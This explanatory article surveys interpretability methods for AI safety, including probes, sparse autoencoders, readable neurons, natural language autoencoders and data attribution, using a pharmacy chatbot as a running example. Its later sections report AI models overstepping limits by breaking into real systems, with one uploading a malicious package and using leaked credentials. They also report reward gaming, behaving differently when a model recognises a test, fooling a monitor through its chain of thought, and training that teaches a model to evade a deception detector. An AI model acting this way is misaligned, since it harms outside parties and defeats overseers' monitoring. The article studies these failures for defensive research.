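A dictionary lists the features present at one place in the model but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. To trace that, researchers often use transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they learn to approximate an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input (InfoQ, 2026). Their features therefore substitute for a step of the model's computation.

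Imagine that the pharmacy's chatbot receives the text "The antidote to an overdose of the active ingredient in Tylenol is" and continues with "acetylcysteine", which is correct. Engineers run the text through the model with transcoders in place of the MLPs. At each layer they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the answer stays the same. They also hold fixed the rescaling and the choice of which tokens attention draws on. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, from the tokens and from the errors:

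contribution of A to B = strength of A × weight of the connection from A to B

Suppose a "Tylenol" feature has strength 3 and its connection to a "paracetamol" feature has weight 1.5. It then contributes 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to the input of "paracetamol". If an "overdose" feature adds 0.5 and the errors add 1, the total input is 6. "Tylenol" accounts for three quarters of that total, and the errors, which are computation nobody has explained, account for a sixth.

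Software works backwards from the answer, draws each feature's contribution as an arrow and removes the weak ones. Researchers then group similar features and try to interpret the remaining graph. They might find a path from "Tylenol" to "paracetamol", which combines with "antidote" to produce "acetylcysteine". This would suggest that the model identifies the ingredient and then looks up its antidote, instead of having memorised the whole sentence.

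The graph describes a stand-in for the model, so the researchers still have to test it on the original. They can subtract the "paracetamol" direction from the activations and check whether "acetylcysteine" becomes less likely. A stricter test is to replace the "paracetamol" direction with the "morphine" direction. If the graph is right, the answer should change to "naloxone", the antidote for opioids. If nothing changes, the graph may be wrong, or the model may have a second way of reaching the answer.

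Even a graph that passes covers only one prompt. Because the engineers held attention fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model drew on the word "Tylenol", and for some prompts that would be the interesting part.

### A test on harmful requests

Imperfect features could still be useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by using features to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, wording meant to trick a model into complying. The team trained its probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. It had hoped that a probe limited to a few readable features would pick up fewer accidental patterns than a probe on the whole activation, and so do better on new jailbreaks.

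The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features did well on prompts like those it had trained on, but distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations generalised worse than one trained on the originals, so part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information about harmful intent.

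*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* summarises a broader comparison with a similar result. Averaged over many datasets, probes on autoencoder features did worse than logistic regression on the activations in every setting tried. Some future form of autoencoder may prove useful, but the post treats that possibility separately from whether current ones are useful. Google DeepMind's team had other disappointing results, including in removing knowledge from models, and gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. This was part of a change in direction described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

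Defenders of autoencoders reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. If someone already has labelled examples of harmful intent, a method trained on the labels will beat one trained without them. But an autoencoder might find concepts that nobody had thought to label. The pharmacy could compare features between conversations that led to complaints and those that didn't, and discover that many of the complaints came from people asking on behalf of a relative. It could then label a few hundred such conversations and train an ordinary probe.

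That is a reasonable use, but less ambitious than a full list of what a model represents. It also makes missing features a bigger concern. If a dictionary contains only a fraction of the true features, as in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the pharmacy can learn something from the features it finds, but failing to find a feature is little evidence that the model lacks it.

### What a dictionary costs

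Google DeepMind has published two large sets of autoencoders for its open models, so that other researchers don't have to train their own. The earlier set, Gemma Scope, has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that producing it took about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B, one of the models the set covers, and that the stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes, roughly the size of a million copies of the English Wikipedia.

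The storage adds up because every token leaves an activation at every place the engineers want to study. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers. At two bytes each, 8 billion tokens at a single place take up

8 billion × 3,584 × 2 bytes ≈ 57 terabytes

and Google used between 4 and 16 billion tokens for each autoencoder.

Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, December 2025) covers the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. It includes autoencoders for three places in every layer, along with transcoders. Transcoders that link features across layers are especially convenient for tracing circuits, but according to *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT*, which describes one part of the set, they exist only for the two smallest models (270 million and 1 billion parameters), which matter least to safety.

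A model's predictions also get worse when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one leading autoencoder usually made a model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit through several layers takes several such replacements, which may make the predictions even worse.

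He argued that papers tend to make this loss look small because they report it on a linear scale. Prediction loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 lowers that probability from about 22% to 13.5%, and a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 lowers it from 1.1% to 0.7%. Both are 39% drops, but a model needs far more training to get from 2.0 down to 1.5 than from 5.0 down to 4.5. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed with the general point but replied that it is hard to find the right curve for converting a given model's loss into an amount of compute. The estimate is also more than two years old, and later autoencoders may do better.

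The pharmacy's customers would not notice this damage if engineers used the autoencoder only to study the chatbot, because the chatbot would still run on its original activations. But the engineers' explanation would describe a worse model than the one customers use.

People also have to interpret the results. If labelling a feature took one minute, labelling 30 million would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. When Anthropic presented its circuit-tracing method in 2025, it estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand one circuit, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Language models can now do much of the labelling, and in 2026 they began to run the experiments too, mostly on neurons.

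### The return to neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the company that makes Auto Steer, and had helped find the original evidence for superposition. He now thinks that he and others misread it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that the neuron for cats and cars, for instance, responded to a V shape that both share.

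InceptionV1 also had faults in its architecture that made its later layers unusually messy. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements, keeping the size and the training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. When he made the network smaller, its neurons became coarser, so that one car neuron covered many kinds of car, but individual neurons didn't respond to unrelated things.

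For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function. He counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate poles because they can do different things. About 7% of poles have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's role spreads to related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

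Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% depends on what counts as a single job and how many weak responses are included. The exact figure matters less for safety than why things share a neuron. An auditor can probably cope with a neuron that responds to both a phrase and its abbreviation, but one that responded to both cough syrup and blackmail would be a much bigger problem.

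In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs to zero, prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write a description of each. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could also write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is a good sign that the descriptions capture something real.

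The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds if most passages don't make a neuron fire, because false alarms can then far outnumber correct ones. The same happens with a monitor that looks for rare dangerous messages.

A separate Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), supports the view that neurons are less confusing than they look. It examines what neurons add to the activation as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to text about two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the evangelist, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

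### What readable neurons leave open

Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. The same news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

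Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't necessarily conflict. Someone could know what nearly every word in a contract means and still not know what the contract commits them to. Similarly, someone could have labels for a model's neurons and still not understand what the model does, because that depends on how very many neurons combine.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.33 million MLP neurons, so 21.5% is roughly 287,000 per token. No person can read that many, and an automated reader would have to summarise them,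 which again raises the question of whether the summary is right.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests how both views could be partly right. She expects models to compress concepts in the activations passed between layers, which must carry many concepts at once, but not in the neurons, where interference would disrupt the computation. If so, neurons could be readable even though the activations between layers still mix concepts together. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models whose architecture is secret.

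### Neurons as detectors and controls

Neurons are the model's own parts, so using them requires no dictionary training and introduces no reconstruction error. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested using neurons directly in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and what they add to the output. The researchers then used those neurons as detectors and steering vectors without further training.

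The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoders gave much the same results but required far more setup. A pharmacy with no labelled conversations could start with neurons and switch to a probe once it had some.

They worked about as well as trained steering vectors. This saves work, but it is a modest achievement, because trained steering often does worse than a well-written prompt once you count the damage steering causes.

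An auditor used the neurons to find behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models, comparing each neuron with its counterpart in the original model. The neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods the researchers tested, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appeared only to hide it.

### Turning activations into sentences

Features and neurons both give an auditor a long list of labels. A natural language autoencoder gives sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning trains both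 to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original:

activation → description in words → rebuilt activation

The idea is that the reconstructor can rebuild an activation only if the description contains what was in it. In the researchers' tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training. They could reveal, for example, a user's occupation when the context implied it.

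But the training doesn't directly reward truth. Suppose a customer asks about a fever medicine, and the verbaliser writes that "a worried mother in Leeds is asking about her toddler's fever". If "toddler" and "fever" are enough for a good reconstruction, training may not penalise the invented mother and Leeds. Training could also lead the two copies to use words in ways that a human reader would misunderstand. Such errors are harder to spot in a fluent sentence than in a list of features, because the false parts look just like the true ones.

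Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods, as anyone using such descriptions should. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents given the descriptions did better than those without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

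The verbaliser takes a lot of computing to run. It is as large as the model it describes, so a 100-token description takes about as much computing as 100 tokens of ordinary output. Describing one activation for each token of a 1,000-token conversation would mean writing 100,000 tokens. The pharmacy could do that for a handful of conversations that had gone wrong, but not to monitor every message.

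## Finding the cause of bad behaviour and correcting it in training

A pharmacy chain whose chatbot has given dangerous answers can use a probe to block similar requests or steer the model away from such replies, but both methods leave the fault in the model. To remove it, developers have to find out what in the training caused it and then train the model differently. This takes analysts' time and extra training runs, but the corrected model usually costs no more to run than the faulty one.

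### One fault from symptom to repair

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, follows a single fault in OLMo 2 7B through every step of finding its cause and correcting it. Ai2, the research institute that makes the OLMo models, publishes their training data and copies of each model from intermediate stages of training, so the researchers could compare the model before and after a particular stage.

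In the supervised fine-tuning stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the direct preference optimisation (DPO) stage, it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and becomes more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the rejected one.

After DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading lies about a competitor but complied when the request limited the message to 50 words. Before DPO, it had refused both requests.

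The researchers hypothesised that DPO had moved the model along some direction in its activations. To find it, they collected 150 prompts on which the two versions behaved differently and ran both answers through the earlier version. They then used the activations to compute a difference-of-means vector, b, which points from the earlier version's answers towards the later version's.

They tested b by adding it to the earlier version as a steering vector. That version then complied with harmful requests, but only when the request included a formatting instruction. This is good evidence that b captured the particular fault, since a direction for general harmfulness should also have worked without the instruction.

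Next they traced the fault to the data. For each of the 378,000 training pairs they computed a similar difference, d, between the preferred and the rejected answer, and compared it with b:

similarity = (b·d) / (length of b × length of d)

The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The highest-ranked pairs, at about 0.59, mostly had harmful or explicit prompts, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. The preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused, so many of the labels appear to be reversed. The lowest-ranked pairs rewarded refusals, some of them excessive. In one pair, the preferred answer was a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme.

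Finally, the researchers changed the data, repeated DPO and measured harmful answers on 120 prompts taken from real conversations.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | No loss in mathematics or instruction following, no rise in needless refusals |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | Small loss in mathematics |
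| Remove answers written by the four worst of 20 source models | 84% | No loss in mathematics |

Two other ways of ranking the data also helped. One had GPT-5-mini judge how toxic each answer was, and the other estimated each pair's influence from the gradients used in training. Both beat the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but the probe did better when they removed more. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge.

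The $30 doesn't include the cost of building the probe. The researchers took 8,000 prompts, with and without the formatting instruction, and sampled 100 answers to each from both versions of the model. Scoring all 3.2 million answers with GPT-5-mini would cost around $2,000 at the judge's price per answer. So the probe is cheap mainly for a developer who will reuse it on several datasets or already has examples of the fault.

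### Looking for a fault nobody has described

Unlike Goodfire, an auditor often doesn't know what to look for and has to form a hypothesis before testing anything. To measure whether tools that examine a model's internals help with this, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and have an investigator look for it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and inventing citations, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

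| Tools the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many plain-text openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up many cases in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes many opening words for the target's own answers | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

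The three best tools are all behavioural. Without the second model, they did no better than ordinary chat, so the gain came from trying many varied prompts at once.

Internal tools helped on the easier targets, which were models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9% across five internal tools. It stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from example conversations. Tools that had helped elsewhere often made the results worse on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of target.

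Behavioural tools clearly did better in this comparison, but part of the problem was the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce relevant evidence without helping the agent solve more cases. The agent used some tools too rarely, failed to separate signal from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, and a stronger investigator might get more from the same readings. Internal tools did help the agents in Anthropic's test of natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences.

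Success rates also depend on how researchers plant the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) had an agent look for biases in models trained on clinical tasks. It found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. The more often a model wrote its bias out, the more often a behavioural audit succeeded (a rank correlation of 0.79). A pharmacy chatbot that treated older customers differently without ever mentioning their age would be harder to catch, and internal tools would be most needed in such cases.

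### When the model recognises the test

Another weakness of behavioural audits is that a model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to such awareness.

To examine this, Anthropic's researchers compared versions of the model from different points in training and looked for features that had become more active on honeypots, artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. They labelled one of these features "fake or suspicious content". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that such features responded to a set of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. The researchers then suppressed the features and repeated the audits.

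In one example from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model had to win a competition to build a content-moderation system and had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but with the feature suppressed, it used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy. Over many audits, settings in which the model showed less awareness of testing in its writing tended to have more misconduct, though the trend was noisy.

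*Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the case for pragmatic interpretability, reports that misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8% after suppression. Sonnet 4.5's misconduct did not exceed that of two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, in any of Anthropic's experiments. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of its improvement over them.

Anthropic points out that recognising a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles, so the model wasn't necessarily hiding bad intentions. The intervention might also have made the model less careful in general, because a feature for suspicious content could plausibly be useful outside tests, for instance in spotting a forged prescription.

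To see whether the features mattered without any intervention, the researchers took ten responses to each of 100 honeypot prompts. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly, and most of the variation had other causes.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used the case to argue against trying to understand a model completely before doing anything useful. He said the method that worked was to take the difference between the activations for two prompts, one telling the model it was in a test and the other telling it that it was talking to a real user. This gives the simple methods slightly too much credit, because suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature had some of the most notable effects. But the case fits his broader view that sparse autoencoders are mainly useful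 for suggesting hypotheses.

Evaluation awareness remains a problem. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on behaviour were still modest.

### What internal evidence added to an incident investigation

In 2026 Anthropic had to explain why several Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises built by an outside company. The models had been told they had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three cases in July, and a fourth came to light in August.

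Anthropic at first thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Its chain of thought described the internet as a simulation throughout.

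Most of the evidence against taking this at face value was behavioural. Investigators showed the outputs of the model's tools, one at a time, to other copies of Mythos 5. These copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems, while the original had clearly said so of 1%. They also edited the transcript just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the network was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without these signs. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, but in 22% of runs it still looked for a simulated way to upload it.

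Anthropic then looked inside the model with two tools. The first, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. When the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The second tool, a natural language autoencoder, produced descriptions of the environment as real for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called it simulated.

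Both results suggest that the model had some doubt it didn't write down, but neither is strong evidence. Natural language autoencoders can invent details. The 19% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report how often the tool writes "this is real" about simulated environments.

The investigators also looked for signs of rationalisation when they asked the model whether it was doing harm. They found stable signs in 103 of 2,430 reassuring answers (4%), such as a description of the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this may just be an accurate description of the text, since the model was writing an argument for carrying on.

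A similar test on a second model allowed a better comparison. This was an internal research model that broke into another company's systems. In 210 answers, the model wrote that it would not attack a real target and then carried on with the task. Ten of these answers showed stable signs of rationalisation, while answers in which it acknowledged that the target was real and stopped showed no reliable sign. We would expect this pattern if the tool were detecting something, though ten cases are few.

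Anthropic calls the internal evidence "weakly suggestive" and trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers more. It would probably have reached much the same conclusion without the internal tools, but they added evidence that didn't depend on the model's own account of itself. Its researchers still disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, so better tools might not settle the matter. METR has begun an independent investigation with access to transcripts and staff. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also argues for outside assessments to protect against a developer's blind spots.

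The investigation found that one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, and about 50% when the chain of thought was removed. The talk of a simulation in the chain of thought had led the monitor to treat the actions as having no real consequences.

Anthropic found no single cause in the training, but it regrets leaving one set of tasks out of the training of the final Mythos 5. These tasks were impossible to complete legitimately, and the model earned reward only by accepting failure and stopping. Anthropic left them out because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazier and because employees found the version without them more usable. In later experiments, training with more such tasks lowered the average severity of biased reasoning to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Developers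 could make and measure this correction without examining the model's activations.

Changing the training also took considerable time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February, after the model began gaming its rewards. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty.

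### Reading preference data before training

It would take less work to find such faults before training on them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried this at Goodfire in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, using Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 made for Olmo 3. They ran the answers through a model that had not yet been trained on them and used a sparse autoencoder to see which features were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. They then grouped features that tend to appear together and predicted that DPO would strengthen the groups that were more active in the preferred answers.

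They then trained the model and found that the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the groups changed (R² = 0.9). Narrower predictions, such as more flattering answers to a certain kind of physics question, accounted for 58%. Many of these concerned clusters making up only about 0.1% of the data.

The 90% figure is impressive, but the same autoencoder supplied both the prediction and the measurement, on prompts from the same dataset. The result is weaker evidence about behaviour on new kinds of prompts, and it can't reveal anything the autoencoder has no features for.

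The method in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* found faults that people could confirm. DPO made the model comply more often with harmful requests presented as fiction. It also made the model add links to answers on sensitive subjects, and nearly all of the links were invented. One cluster of training data consisted of requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The preferred answers contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals. After DPO, the model wrote such stories enthusiastically, a behaviour that developers would have been unlikely to test for.

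In a September 2026 account, Ai2 stresses that much of this depended on open data. Goodfire needed the individual pairs, the intermediate versions of the model and the training recipe. A pharmacy that rents a closed model has none of these, though it could examine the data it uses for its own fine-tuning.

### Four ways to change what the model learns

Once developers have found an unwanted trait in the data, they can remove the examples or words that carry it, or penalize the trait in the reward. They can also train the model with a prompt that asks for the trait and leave the prompt out afterwards, or steer the model during training.

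The last of these is best known from persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, computed as a difference of means. Researchers can use it to flag training examples that would strengthen the trait, an idea that Goodfire's work on OLMo 2 extended. They can also add the vector during training, which steers the model towards the trait they don't want. If the pharmacy's example answers flatter customers, the model learns less flattery from them because the vector already makes it flattering. Once the developers turn the vector off after training, the model should flatter less than it otherwise would.

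Bhalla and colleagues first tested the four approaches on traits they had planted. One was mentioning goblins, which the model did in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. All four approaches could reduce such traits substantially, though removing individual words worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence.

Faults that occurred naturally were harder to correct. When the researchers tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, they usually reduced emojis and tables as well. Penalties based on autoencoder features were more selective but had a weaker overall effect. The researchers also compared methods for handling harmful requests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Changing the reward was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests but not of harmless ones. It also kept much of the accuracy that DPO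 had added.

The researchers tried to reduce four narrow faults: flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognition of test questions and invented links. The best method lowered all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it was partial. The fan fiction persisted even after they removed examples of it, probably because an earlier stage of training contained many more.

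*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* raises a broader doubt about whether removing examples works. Its experiments used a probe, a language-model judge and methods based on Goodfire's to pick out, from a set of 25,000 examples, those most responsible for a behaviour. They then compared removing those examples with removing examples at random. Many general habits came back even when a model trained only on coding or reasoning examples. Training may shift the model into an assistant-like mode that includes these habits, in which case no small group of examples is responsible. Refusal was the main exception, and Goodfire's largest successes also concern refusal, so they may come from an unusually favourable case.

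### Rewards computed from features

The penalty method needs a score s for how strongly an answer shows the trait, which can come from a probe, a steering direction or an autoencoder feature. The developer replaces the reward r with

new reward = r − λs

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Its effect is easiest to see in an idealised version of preference training:

probability after training ∝ probability before × e^(reward / β)

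The constant β limits how far training moves the model from its starting point. Say the pharmacy's chatbot starts out equally likely to flatter a customer or to correct them. If raters give flattery a reward of 2 and correction a reward of 1, and β is 1, the trained model will flatter about 2.7 times as often as it corrects. If the flattery feature scores 3 on the flattering answer and 0 on the correction, a λ of 0.5 changes the rewards to 0.5 and 1. The model will then correct customers about 1.6 times as often as it flatters them.

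This works only if the feature separates flattery from behaviour the pharmacy wants. If a polite correction scores 2 on the same feature, its reward falls from 1 to 0, and the model learns to be curt. Bhalla and colleagues had a related problem with general sycophancy. The preference data contained few clear examples of it, and a large penalty lowered accuracy on other tasks while sycophancy stayed at about its level before DPO.

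Reversing the sign in the same formula strengthens a trait. The researchers used this to make a model more playful, and its accuracy fell roughly linearly as they gave the trait more weight. *SparseRM* (2025) builds the reward model itself from autoencoder features that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones, then uses it to filter new answers for further rounds of preference training. To correct invented links, Goodfire expects to need rewritten data or reinforcement learning with feature-based rewards.

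All of these methods use the detector only during training. The finished model has the same number of parameters and doesn't need the autoencoder, so running it takes no more compute than before. The extra work is in choosing λ, because each new value means training the model again and repeating the tests.

### How training can spoil a detector

Training that penalises a model's score on a detector can remove the behaviour, or it can change how the model represents the behaviour so that the detector misses it. For example, a model's activations might consist of two numbers, with a deception probe that reads only the first. A deceptive answer with activations (3, 1) scores 3. Training could move the activations to (0, 1), where the deception is gone, or to (0, 4), where later layers get the same information from the second number. The probe scores both at 0, so the penalty is the same. In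 the second case, the developers might wrongly conclude that the model had become honest, and they could no longer use the probe to monitor it for deception.

The same concern applies to the chain of thought, which is why Anthropic tries not to train on it.

In a related experiment, Bhalla and colleagues steered a model towards refusal during training and found that the refusal vector had less effect on it afterwards. Computing a new vector from the trained model recovered only part of the effect, so a shift in the direction doesn't fully explain the loss. They suggest that the data pushed the model away from refusal, so training favoured changes that counteracted the steering. Steering on the rejected answers instead of the preferred ones preserved the vector's effect better. The experiment is only indirect evidence because it didn't penalise a detector, but it shows that training can weaken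 an internal control that researchers rely on.

The risk depends on how developers use the detector in training. If they use it to remove examples beforehand, the model being trained can't affect the scores. Nor can it affect them when they set a penalty in DPO, if a frozen copy of the model scores the fixed answers in advance. The risk is greater in reinforcement learning, where the model writes new answers and can learn which ones score well. It is greatest when the detector reads the activations of the model being trained and passes gradients back through them, because the gradients give the direction in which to change the activations to lower the score.

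Researchers who accept some of this risk generally want a check that is not used in training, such as a second detector or a behavioural test. They are also more comfortable taking the risk with traits that are visible in the output. If training spoiled a flattery detector, people would soon notice, because they can see whether an answer flatters the customer. The detector may be the only evidence of deception, so its failure could go unnoticed.

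Anthropic added a classifier to detect attempts to escape from its reinforcement-learning environments. It says it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection, but doesn't explain how. Discarding flagged runs would avoid penalising them directly, though an escape that the classifier missed could still earn a reward.

The pharmacy could build two flattery detectors from separate sets of examples and train the model against only one. If that detector's score fell by 80%, the other's fell by only 20%, and customers received nearly as much flattery as before, the training would mostly have taught the model to get past the first detector.

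## Language models built to be interpretable

Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders are used on models that nobody designed to be interpretable. Developers can instead constrain a model from the start of training so that part of its computation has labels people understand. Researchers have disagreed since before language models existed about whether such constraints make a model less accurate.

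### The dispute over accuracy

The usual view has been that it does. People can follow a rule only if it uses few facts and combines them simply, and a model that may use everything in any combination should predict at least as well. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, state this formally for models that predict from a summary of the input. If Z is the input, C a list of concept scores computed from it, Ŷ the model's prediction and Y the right answer, then

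I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

where I(Y; X) is the amount of information that X contains about Y. Suppose a pharmacy's records reduce each patient's weight to "light" or "heavy". No model that sees only the records can work out a dose that depends on the exact weight.

But the two sides can also be equal, because a summary may lose nothing that matters. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that developers should build interpretable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Her case is strongest for tabular data, where each column already means something, such as a defendant's age or number of earlier arrests, and simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether any high-stakes decision needs a black box, and adds that most people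 never try to build an interpretable model.

Neither side's argument settles the matter for language models. Unlike a column in a table, a token can change meaning with context. "Cold" can be an illness or a temperature, and the model has to work out which. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts that the next word depends on, and the model has to choose among perhaps 100,000 tokens at every step. The trade-off argument shows only that a loss is possible, not how large it would be, and it applies only if everything has to pass through the readable summary.

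### From text to concepts to output

A concept bottleneck model first turns the input into scores for named concepts, then computes its output from those scores:

text → concept scores → output

Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020 for classification. Training minimises the sum of a prediction loss and a concept loss, usually with a weight on the concept loss. The prediction loss penalises wrong outputs, as in any model. The concept loss penalises concept scores that disagree with labels on the training text, much as in training a probe.

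Without the concept loss, the score for a concept such as "children's medicine" could end up representing anything that helps prediction. Even with this loss, a score can contain information beyond the concept it is named for. For example, a "sports" score might also contain information about gender. This problem is called concept leakage.

A list of concepts will always miss things that matter for the next word, such as spelling, grammar and rare names. Later designs therefore add an extra channel without labels. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use two such channels in Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They place a concept module after the last layer, where it splits the final activation h into three parts:

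h = k + u + e

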